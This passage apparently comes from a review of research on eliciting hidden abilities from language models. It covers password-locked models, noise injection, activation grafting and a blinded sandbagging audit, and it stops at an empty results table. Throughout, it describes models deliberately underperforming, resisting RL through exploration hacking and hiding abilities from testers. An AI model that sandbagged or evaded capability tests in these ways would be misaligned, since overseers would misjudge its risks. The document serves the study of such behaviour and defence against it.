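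The researchers also checked their methods against the correct answers many times while developing them. They kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process, which limits how much it could bias the results. However, people testing for dangerous capabilities couldn't have developed the methods this way.

### Later attempts to do better

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Most attempts to raise it further failed: relabelling the data with the trained student and starting again, dropping the examples on which a probe disagreed with the weak labels, and training on the probe's labels instead. The confidence loss beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but chance could explain the differences (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with Burns and colleagues,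 who saw little effect at such model sizes.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model's own labels for questions it seems able to answer and smoothed versions of the weak labels for the rest, and reports an improvement over the usual training. The 1.8-billion-parameter weak model scored 79% to 84% on the reported tests, and the 14-billion-parameter strong model's ceiling was 90% to 93%. Closing the whole gap would add only about ten points, so a high PGR here would be weak evidence about a model far more capable than its testers.

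EleutherAI suggested that plain training on weak labels might already bring out nearly everything a model knows about these tasks. A 2026 experiment at Anthropic gives reason to doubt that this holds for other tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built new tests on chat preferences, mathematics and code, and used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The larger model had therefore been capable of almost the full ceiling performance even when the researchers' methods failed to elicit it.

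That is a warning about how much honest testers can miss, but they could not easily copy the agents' success. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR, and the server needed the correct answers to compute it. Some of the methods they found on other data had nothing to do with elicitation. On the mathematics questions, for instance, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one. (The researchers used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to exploit.)

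Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, changing only the settings. One worked on both, but the other failed on code. The second method relied on the strong model's answers before any training, which were poor for code. They also tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were not strong enough to correct the weak labels. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit those preferences, since they tried only one way of asking.

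### Training on easy problems

The evidence on whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, from 2024, models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. In the other, the benefit of training on easy data shrank as the questions got harder.

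They suspected that part of the disagreement came from asking people which questions were hard. So they took the published results of thousands of language models on six question sets and estimated difficulty from these, with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model answers correctly 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and 27% of the time when it is one unit below. Kordi and colleagues divided each question set into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, where the model sometimes did worse than before training. Testers should therefore also keep the model's score from before training and use the higher of the two.

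Human ratings of difficulty were a poor guide to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. A model may find a question hard that a chemist considers elementary, and find one from the hazardous part of the test easy. Testers who use expert opinion to build an "easy" training set may therefore not know how much harder the test is for the model.

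Kordi and colleagues used only SFT, and other training methods seem to generalize better. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on procedures of limited complexity and tested them on longer ones, which resemble multi-step hazards more closely than quiz questions do. Every method except plain SFT improved performance on the hard cases. Models had more trouble transferring a procedure to a different form of presentation than to a more complex case. This could matter to a tester who trains a model on written descriptions of attacks and then tests it at a command line.

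The content of the training prompt can matter as much as the training method. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find breaches of simple coding rules and tested them on subtler rules. Each prompt stated the rule to look for. According to the researchers, SFT taught the model the output format, and a second stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers encouraged it to handle the harder rules. A model trained on the same 50,000 examples, but with a general request to find problems in place of the rules, scored zero on the harder rules. Easy examples may therefore be useful mainly for teaching a model to follow a description of the task. If so, evaluators of dangerous capabilities also need a good description of the hard task.

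Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues warn in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that training on easy data doesn't work very well in practice when the hard data differ enough from it.

### Labels from the model itself

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no supervisor, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). A pretrained model labels a set of examples, for example by marking proposed solutions to mathematics problems true or false, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on its own labels.

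ICM searches for labels that fit together. The first measure of fit is mutual predictability. The researchers hide one label, show the model all the other labelled examples in its prompt, and record the probability that it gives to the hidden label. They do this for every example in the labelled set D and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. The sum is high when all the labels follow a single concept that the model can pick up from the prompt, such as mathematical correctness.

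Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second measure, I(D), counts logical contradictions. Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be true, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. The overall score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

Consider two pairs of claims in which exactly one claim of each pair is true. Suppose the model can predict each correct label with probability 0.9 from the other three. Then P(D) = 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42, there are no contradictions, and U(D) ≈ −21. Now label all four claims "true", and suppose each label has a probability of 0.99. P(D) rises to −0.04. Each contradictory pair counts twice, once in each order, so I(D) = 4 and U(D) ≈ −6. With these numbers, the useless labelling gets the better score. Wen and colleagues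 did find that maximising the score left many contradictions, and they therefore included a repair step in the search:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. The search favours unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones, but it can also return to an old example and correct it.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of all the others.
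4. Repair any contradictions this causes, by trying the consistent labels for each conflicting pair and keeping those with the highest score.
5. Keep the changes if U(D) has risen. If it has changed by some negative amount Δ, keep them with probability e^(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls from 10 as the search goes on.

At the start, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted. After a thousand steps, T is about 1.3 and the chance is 2%. Accepting such changes early helps the search recover from a bad start. In one experiment, the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately.

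The resulting labels were nearly as useful as correct ones. The table shows the percentage of test questions that Llama 3 models answered correctly after fine-tuning on different labels.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
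| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 (one person's label per example) | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Without training or examples, the same models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks, which is at or near chance. A tester who used only a simple prompt would have concluded that the models had hardly any ability at these tasks.

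Wen and colleagues included the blog posts because models are much better than people at guessing an author's gender. Five annotators got about 60% right, compared with 80% for the model after ICM. The model's own labels elicited this ability when human labels could not. Hazard testers may likewise be worse than the model at the task they are testing.

The model learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels that the researchers made by taking correct labels and flipping some at random. Burns and colleagues had found random flips less harmful than a supervisor's mistakes, so the two results seem to conflict. A possible explanation is that ICM's mistakes occur mostly on questions the model would get wrong anyway, so training on them does little harm.

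Wen and colleagues showed a limit of ICM with a task designed to defeat it. They built pairs of poems in which one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told about the sun. ICM did no better than chance because the preference wasn't salient to the model, meaning prominent among the concepts it would naturally apply to the task. A few correct examples might have conveyed the preference, but ICM doesn't use any.

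The largest test involved an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of replies using a variant of ICM for long texts, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to grade the assistant during RL. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored both. The two did equally well on average, which is also evidence of spillover. The assistant trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues' post *Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 and trained without human supervision outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

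The reward models show more of a gap. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 6% but did worse than training on 5,000. On the two hardest parts of the evaluation, most reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Testers without good labels would have missed that performance, though the model may have learned some of it from the labels.

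### Why coherent labels can be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why a model's agreement with itself can have anything to do with the truth. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as the logarithm of its joint probability:

log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to write down the answers using the model's predictions as a code. A hundred arbitrary yes-or-no labels take 100 bits. If the labels follow a concept that lets the model predict each one with probability 0.9, they take about 15. Maximising coherence therefore means looking for the labels with the shortest description. ICM is closely related, but it predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

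Qiu and colleagues then consider a learner with N correct labels, which chooses the set of answers that has the highest accuracy on those labels minus a penalty for length. For a set that costs L bits, the penalty is

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. They prove that, among penalties of this type, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring length with the distribution closest to the one that produced the true answers. In practice, that is the pretrained model. What looks like learning without supervision thus draws on what the model absorbed in pretraining. This also accounts for the poems, since a preference for the sun takes more bits to describe than the model's ordinary idea of a good poem.

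The guarantee has little direct use when labels are scarce. With N = 16, δ = 0.05 and a set of answers that takes only 15 bits to encode, the penalty is about 1.06, which exceeds the highest possible accuracy of 1. For the case with no labels, as in ICM, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when coherence is enough. The theory also assumes that the order of examples doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models. It is better suited to explaining why ICM works on familiar concepts than to justifying a tester's decision to clear a model.

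### When another concept is more salient

The most coherent labels might follow the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, with methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy labels. One method, bootstrapped prompting, has the model relabel a set of examples several times, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Its labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute to produce.

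In one experiment, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two candidates, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually lowered it by less than two. In another experiment, the model had to judge whether public statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

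Canavan and colleagues also asked models to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. They measured success by the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence above a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, only one method exceeded 0.75, a probe trained on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion one. The confidence loss may also work poorly when malicious examples are rare. EleutherAI's version rounds the student's predictions up or down at their recent median, so it pushes about half of them each way. If one example in a hundred is malicious, it pushes nearly half of the predictions in the wrong direction.

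The methods were also overconfident. Given a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions that have no right answer, they were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to show that the labels are sound. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so those methods may be more robust, but they warn that any such method can fail unnoticed because testers use it when they have no answers to check it against.

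### Salience in hazardous tasks

In nearly all of these experiments, a model chooses between two answers, whereas a hazardous task requires a long series of steps. Burns and colleagues leave complicated generative tasks to future work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) moves toward such tasks by training a strong model on a weaker model's sequences of actions, including failed ones. The paper warns that the strong model may also learn any misalignment in the weak model.

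A small shortfall on single steps can also become a large one on the whole task. Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A supervisor that gets 90% of steps right completes the attack 12% of the time. A trained student that gets 95% right completes it 36% of the time, and a model at a ceiling of 98% completes it 67% of the time. The PGR is 0.63 for single steps but only 0.43 for the whole attack, so a PGR from a classification experiment would overstate how much of the gap the student closes on the attack.

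The Claude assistant shows one way to extend elicitation from classification to longer tasks, which is to elicit the model's judgement of which attempt is better and use that judgement as the grade in RL. For hazard tests, this requires the model to have a salient concept of whether an attempt would work. In computer security it probably often does, since models see a lot of code along with reports of whether it ran, and testers can confirm the result on a practice machine. This is more doubtful in biology, because published protocols seldom describe failed attempts. The model's most salient concept may instead be whether a protocol reads like a published one. Labels based on this concept would be coherent but could still be wrong about the step that matters most.

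The abilities that testers most want to find may be less salient than those in the experiments, a point Greenblatt and colleagues make about hidden abilities in realistic models. Burns and colleagues list how to define salience well as an open question, and testers can't yet measure salience directly. They can try an elicitation method on a harmless task that resembles the hazardous one and has known answers, such as a protocol for an innocuous microbe. If the method fails there, testers have good reason to distrust a low score on the hazardous task. Success would be less informative, because the model has probably read far more about the harmless task.

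## Experiments on models trained to hide an ability

The larger models in those experiments were not hiding any ability. To learn whether elicitation also works on a model that hides one, researchers build a model organism, a model they have deliberately given a problem so that they can test methods against a known truth. In this case, they train a model to do a task badly, then act as testers and try to recover the good performance.

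### How a password supplies the ceiling

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the password-locked model, which much of the later work builds on. For each problem, they collected a good answer from a strong model and a poor answer from a weak one. They then fine-tuned a capable model to give the good answer when the prompt contained a password and the poor answer when it did not. The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In four-fifths of the training prompts with poor answers, they replaced the password with a different sentence, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would learn to respond only to the real password.

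A tester who doesn't know the password sees a weak model. The researchers do know it, so they can measure what the model is capable of, and this score is the ceiling that real tests lack. To express how much of the hidden ability a method recovers, they can use the PGR formula with the locked score in place of the weak supervisor's:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

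The researchers also know that the model had the ability before elicitation began, so they have less reason to worry that the model learned it from the elicitation.

The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The capable models had about 7 billion parameters. On the first three tasks, the poor answers came from a 1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first trained to imitate the good answers. It imitated them badly but did attempt the tasks.

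### Good and bad demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did not do much better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. In a post about the results, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that this is because each multiple-choice answer contains so little information. Sixteen worked solutions from an expert should therefore be far more useful to a tester than sixteen multiple-choice answers.

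The set-up made the testers' job easier in some ways. GPT-4 wrote the coding demonstrations, and the good answers that the password unlocked came from a model trained on other GPT-4 solutions, so the demonstrations resembled what the locked model could already write. The researchers also chose how long to train by comparing test scores, which a real tester could not do without the answer key.

On code critiques, training on reference critiques left the score well below the ceiling. The critiques that the password unlocked came from a model that had also gone through RL, and they were better than the references. Using that model's own critiques as demonstrations brought the score very close to the ceiling. So the training could remove the lock, and the earlier gap was due to the demonstrations.

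Training on worse demonstrations recovered less of the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a less capable model. The trained models scored higher than Llama-7B but below the ceiling, often far below it, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. The researchers conclude that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

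In one variant, the researchers also trained the model to imitate the intermediate demonstrator when given a second password. When they then trained it on that demonstrator's answers, it matched the demonstrator's score faster and more closely than other locked models did, as the theory would predict for a model that can already imitate its supervisor.

### Unlocking one subject with examples from another

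Testers may have good demonstrations for only part of a field. To simulate this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one part and tested them on the rest. They divided the mathematics problems by topic and by difficulty, and the exam questions by subject. They also locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, to see whether training on one would unlock the other.

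Training on one part usually recovered about as much of the hidden ability as training on a mixture of all of them, although results varied between exam subjects. In mathematics, this was also true across difficulty levels. Kordi and colleagues had found that in ordinary models, the benefit shrank as the gap between levels grew. A likely reason for the difference is that a locked model only has to stop imitating a weak one, while an ordinary model has to get better at hard problems.

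This result is encouraging for a tester who wants to train on harmless microbiology and measure hazardous microbiology. Unlocking spread between parts even when each had its own password, which the researchers had thought might prevent it. But models with separate passwords were locked less well than models with one password for everything. They did better without the password and worse with it, especially when the parts were hard to tell apart, as levels of difficulty are. A model that distinguished more sharply between the tasks it meant to fail and other tasks might not unlock so readily.

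The researchers left one category of problems out of the locking, then tried to unlock the model by training it on demonstrations from that category. The lock had spread to that category anyway, and unlocking the model took about as many demonstrations as usual.

### Grades without demonstrations

If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a right answer, they can use RL. Greenblatt and colleagues tried expert iteration and iterated DPO, in which the model writes two answers to each problem and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. On programming and code critiques, both methods recovered most of the hidden ability, provided the locked model's poor answers were good enough to start from.

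RL worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that gave few right answers for RL to reward. RL could not unlock a model that had been locked to produce random tokens instead of poor answers, since RL needs an early success to reinforce.

Fine-tuning the locked model on a few answers before RL made a large difference, and RL then often reached a high score in fewer steps. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model that was better than the model the locked model was trained to imitate, but still not good. The researchers advise ending the fine-tuning earlier than the score on held-out problems would suggest.

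RL also requires many graded attempts. Expert iteration used 32,000 in all, and twelve rounds of iterated DPO used 26,400, with two answers to each of 1,100 problems in each round. A program can grade that many attacks on a practice machine, but no laboratory could test 32,000 biology protocols, so the grader there would have to be something other than a laboratory test, such as another model. The researchers tried this for programming by having GPT-3.5 rate the programs from 1 to 5 instead of running them. Learning was faster at first, but performance eventually got worse because the programs with the highest ratings were not always correct.

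### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

An outside tester may not be able to fine-tune a model. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with less demanding methods. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts correctly answered examples in the prompt. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's reply, such as a phrase that commits it to stating the correct answer. In activation steering, the tester adds a fixed quantity to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to push its behaviour in some direction.

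Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide two abilities: answering multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and solving programming problems. Some models had only an ordinary password lock. Others had also undergone circuit breaking, training that changes a model's internal representations as well as its outputs. The researchers expected this to make the lock harder to remove.

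On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both types of model, and combining techniques helped, but steering did not work. On the programming problems, prompting failed with the circuit-broken models, and only training succeeded, either on demonstrations or with anti-refusal training, which discourages the model from refusing requests. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, anti-refusal training if there are no good demonstrations, and a combination of prompting techniques if the tester can't train the model.

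A tester who tried these methods only on quiz questions would have concluded that prompting was enough. But prompting may have worked there partly because the locks were weak. Greenblatt and colleagues call their password-locked models a poor fit for testing prompts because they made no special effort to harden them. The programming results are more relevant to hazards that take many steps. Fortunately, fine-tuning also needs the fewest demonstrations when answers are long.

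### Adding noise to the weights

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added a small random number to every weight in a model and tested it again, without using demonstrations or training. The idea is that the noise damages the behaviour that hides an ability before it damages the ability itself, so the right amount of noise may raise a sandbagging model's score.

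The tester needs access to the weights and enough computing power to run the test many times. The researchers tried noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws at each level, or about 500 runs. This procedure consistently raised the scores of models that the researchers had instructed to underperform. In 61% to 100% of individual trials, depending on the model, the gain was larger than any they saw from noise in the same model without that instruction. Noise also improved password-locked models, but never when the password was in the prompt.

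The comparison with an honest version of the model is important because some runs will score well by luck. On a 100-question test that a model gets right half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the best of 500 independent runs would typically be about 15 points too high. Someone testing a suspect model has no honest version to compare it with. The tester also needs questions with known answers to tell whether the score has risen.

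*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with fine-tuning on four correct demonstrations, again in models instructed to underperform. On MMLU, noise raised Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24% to 33%, while fine-tuning raised it to 68%. Qwen3-32B reached 56% with noise and 64% with fine-tuning. Noise did not help GPT-OSS-20B, whereas fine-tuning added 15 points. On this evidence, noise is more useful for detecting sandbagging than for measuring the hidden ability. An unexpected rise in accuracy is a reason to suspect sandbagging, but the new score may still be far below what the model can do.

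### Changing activations inside the model

Steering had failed in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments, but more targeted changes to a model's activations did better in 2026. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, looked for the place where such a change would work. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to a running list of numbers that the later layers read. Tan and his co-authors gave a model 40 questions under an honest condition and a locked one, and averaged this list at every layer. The line between the two averages is what they call the sandbagging axis. Their intervention, a graft, moves the model to the honest position on this axis and changes nothing else:

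h → h + (t − h·v)v

Here h is the list of numbers, v is a unit vector along the axis, and t is the average honest position on that axis. If the locked model is at −3 and the honest average is 2, the graft adds 5 units in the direction v.

They explain the timing by comparing the axis to a sticky note on an exam paper. The early layers write "sandbag" on the note, and a later layer reads it and writes an answer on the page. Erasing the note doesn't help if it's done too early, because another layer may write the instruction again, or if the answer is already on the page.

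The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that underperformed on science questions because of a prompt, fine-tuning or RL. A graft at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the hidden performance in 28 of 33 cases, with a median recovery of 96%. The layer with the strongest sandbagging signal predicted the layer where the graft worked best, with a correlation of 0.84. The graft recovered almost nothing in circuit-broken models, where underperformance did not depend on one axis.

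Tan and colleagues therefore tried a second method on models with a password. They stored part of the model's internal state from a prompt that contained the password and inserted it while the model answered questions without the password. This restored the full ability, even in the circuit-broken models. Internal state from a prompt with a wrong password in the same format worked equally well, so the models had learned to respond to something less specific than the exact password. Greenblatt and colleagues used their swordfish sentences to prevent this.

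Both methods require access to the model's internals and an example of the model behaving honestly. Getting that example from a password-locked model requires the password or something close to it, and a tester who already knows the password doesn't need a graft. Tan and colleagues leave grafting without such an example to future work. They also point out that anyone with enough access to use their methods could fine-tune the model instead. For now, their work is more useful for understanding how sandbagging happens than for testing a suspect model.

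*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares grafting with fine-tuning and reports equal results on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting recovered 94% and 99% of the performance gap, while changes in a random direction recovered almost none of it. On a third, built from a different base model, grafting recovered only 44%.

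Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from one part of the text to another. They gave a model the same 400 questions twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to underperform, and measured which heads' outputs varied together. When the model was sandbagging, heads had fewer strong links to the groups they otherwise belonged to. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links.

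Switching off selected attention heads requires access to the model's internals but no demonstrations. On MMLU, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 27% to 65%, about as much as fine-tuning on four demonstrations did. Switching off random heads made no difference. Performance under the honest instruction never fell by more than 1.25 points. The size of the effect on Mistral-24B is less certain, with a gain of 29 points in one comparison but 12 to 18 in another that used the full set of test questions. The researchers tuned the settings of every method on questions with known answers, so testers would need some of these questions.

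In a second version of the method, Niyigaba and colleagues used correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to the selected heads. With four demonstrations, Qwen3-32B reached 70% on average, and repeated runs differed by about a point. Full fine-tuning averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. A low score from one fine-tuning run on four examples may therefore be bad luck, so it makes sense to repeat the training several times and keep the best result.

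The same researchers tried the methods on models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. They did not use the password, so they prefilled the model's reply to get something close to an honest run. The table gives the percentage of questions the models then answered correctly. "Instruct" models are "base" models that have been further trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
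|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Noise | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Trained adjustments to heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, where a simple prompt worked much better. This is probably because the main comparisons in this paper used only four examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. With noise, every model still scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, as one would expect if the models were still avoiding correct answers. No method was best on every model. Prefilling, for example, was excellent on one circuit-broken model and poor on the other. It therefore makes sense for testers to try several methods and use the highest score.

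### Is planted underperformance easier to remove?

Researchers trained all of these models to underperform. A model that came to hide an ability without anyone intending it might be much harder to unlock, in which case these results would make testers too confident.

Some of the evidence supports this worry. Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that further fine-tuning easily undoes. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Models trained with the lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent as models that learned the task first and were locked later by fine-tuning. They still needed only a small number of demonstrations, but this was a toy task.

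The researchers also found that fine-tuning a locked model on a few of the weak model's own poor answers raised its score slightly on two of the four main tasks. Poor answers should not teach a model to do better, so the training probably disturbed a fragile lock. They think this explains only a small part of their main results. In the toy task, the effect appeared only in models locked by fine-tuning, though they call that finding preliminary.

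Roger and Greenblatt add that a password-locked model has seen many examples of the good behaviour it is hiding, whereas a scheming model would have to work out for itself how to perform well. That could make the scheming model slower to unlock, although smarter models usually learn from fewer examples. On balance, Roger and Greenblatt thought that for a task as narrow as their mathematics problems, 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the gap in a scheming model. The results hardly apply to a dishonest developer, who could probably rig the fine-tuning.

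Roger and Greenblatt are less confident about RL and about whether unlocking a model in one subject also unlocks it in others. Nothing in a password-locked model resists this spread, but a scheming model might have some control over how it generalizes from its training. A locked model also imitates a weak model that is trying to do the task, which gives RL something to reward. A scheming model could avoid good attempts altogether. Roger and Greenblatt suggest a stricter experiment in which a second team retrains the model at intervals during RL to keep the ability hidden, provided the model still fits its training data. They think strong guarantees from RL would need a precaution like this.

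By 2026, researchers had built models that withstood some kinds of elicitation. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes models that resisted RL on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. However, supervised fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly recovered the hidden abilities.

Training models whose hidden ability is harder to unlock addresses part of the objection. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that if a few rounds of prompting can unlock a model, researchers learn little from that success about how well the same methods would work on a more capable one.

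Another reply is that testing a method on organisms made in different ways can show whether it works on sandbagging in general or only on one kind of lock. Greenblatt and colleagues changed the weak model that their locked models imitated. They also replaced the password with a change of language and mathematical notation, so that a model did well in English and badly in Spanish, or the reverse. Unlocking was about as easy as before. Tan and colleagues also varied how the models learned to underperform. Their RL-trained models had no wrong answers to copy and were rewarded for failing whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation. A graft at one layer worked in 13 of 15 of these models, compared with 12 of 15 that had learned the lock from examples.

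This is good evidence that the sandbagging axis is not a by-product of one training recipe. It is weaker evidence about sandbagging that was not deliberately trained, because researchers chose all of these recipes and tested them on small models with multiple-choice questions. In the circuit-broken models, a single extra stage of training defeated a method that works on three other kinds of lock. Testing on several kinds of lock is therefore as useful for finding where a method fails as for showing that it works.

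Sandbagging that researchers did not induce might begin with a model reasoning about its situation. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during RL when they have enough information about their training, though they seldom turn this reasoning into consistent action. If sandbagging does begin this way, models prompted to sandbag may resemble it more closely than password-locked models do, because their weights are unchanged and they must work out how to fail. But their prompts explicitly tell them to underperform, and the researchers testing them know which models received that instruction and for which tasks. The UK institute's auditing game withheld this information from the testers.

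## A blinded audit by the UK AI Security Institute

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues withheld that information from the testers. In their contest, one team built the models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. The results, published in December 2025, are evidence about the testers' judgement as well as their methods.

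### The rules

A red team of three or four people supplied five models for each game, and a blue team of the same size tested them. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the red team supplied a password. A harmless model could score at most 5 points below the released model it was made from, because with a larger drop nobody could have been sure that it wasn't underperforming under some conditions. The red team could give any model odd habits, so that the blue team couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of sandbagging. Earlier blinded audits had not included harmless models built to mislead the testers.

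The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every harmless one at most 50%. It also had to back each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

The final game followed a short trial game and had two phases with the same five models. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune them on up to sixteen correct demonstrations from Claude Opus, a stronger model. The team did not learn its results between the phases. It could not compare the five models with one another, since a real tester may have only one suspect model, but it could compare each with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be harmless.

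The red team chose five tasks: reasoning puzzles, code completion, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe against a perfect player, and hacking challenges in which the model uses a command line to find a hidden string.

### Two sandbaggers and three decoys

The red team made both sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first, Cedar, imitated the small reference model on most tasks unless its input began with a password of three otherwise unused tokens. The red team trained Cedar to match the small model's probability for every possible next token, without using any of the five tasks in the training. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they were the kind a real, weaker model makes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it wrote that the four chairs were not instruments, but gave them a number in its list anyway and answered 8. With the password, it gave the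 correct answer, 11.

Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed only on the hacking challenges. It failed when the prompt listed the available tools with the usual four-space indentation, often because it wrote its commands in a format that would not run. It did better with two-space indentation. It also overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions.

Baobab had the same verbal habits as Oak but did not hide any capabilities. Neither did Maple, which sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was the reference model with 300 extra layers that passed their input on unchanged. It had 73 billion parameters and ran slowly, but it was no more capable than the 8-billion-parameter original.

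### What the blue team concluded

The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
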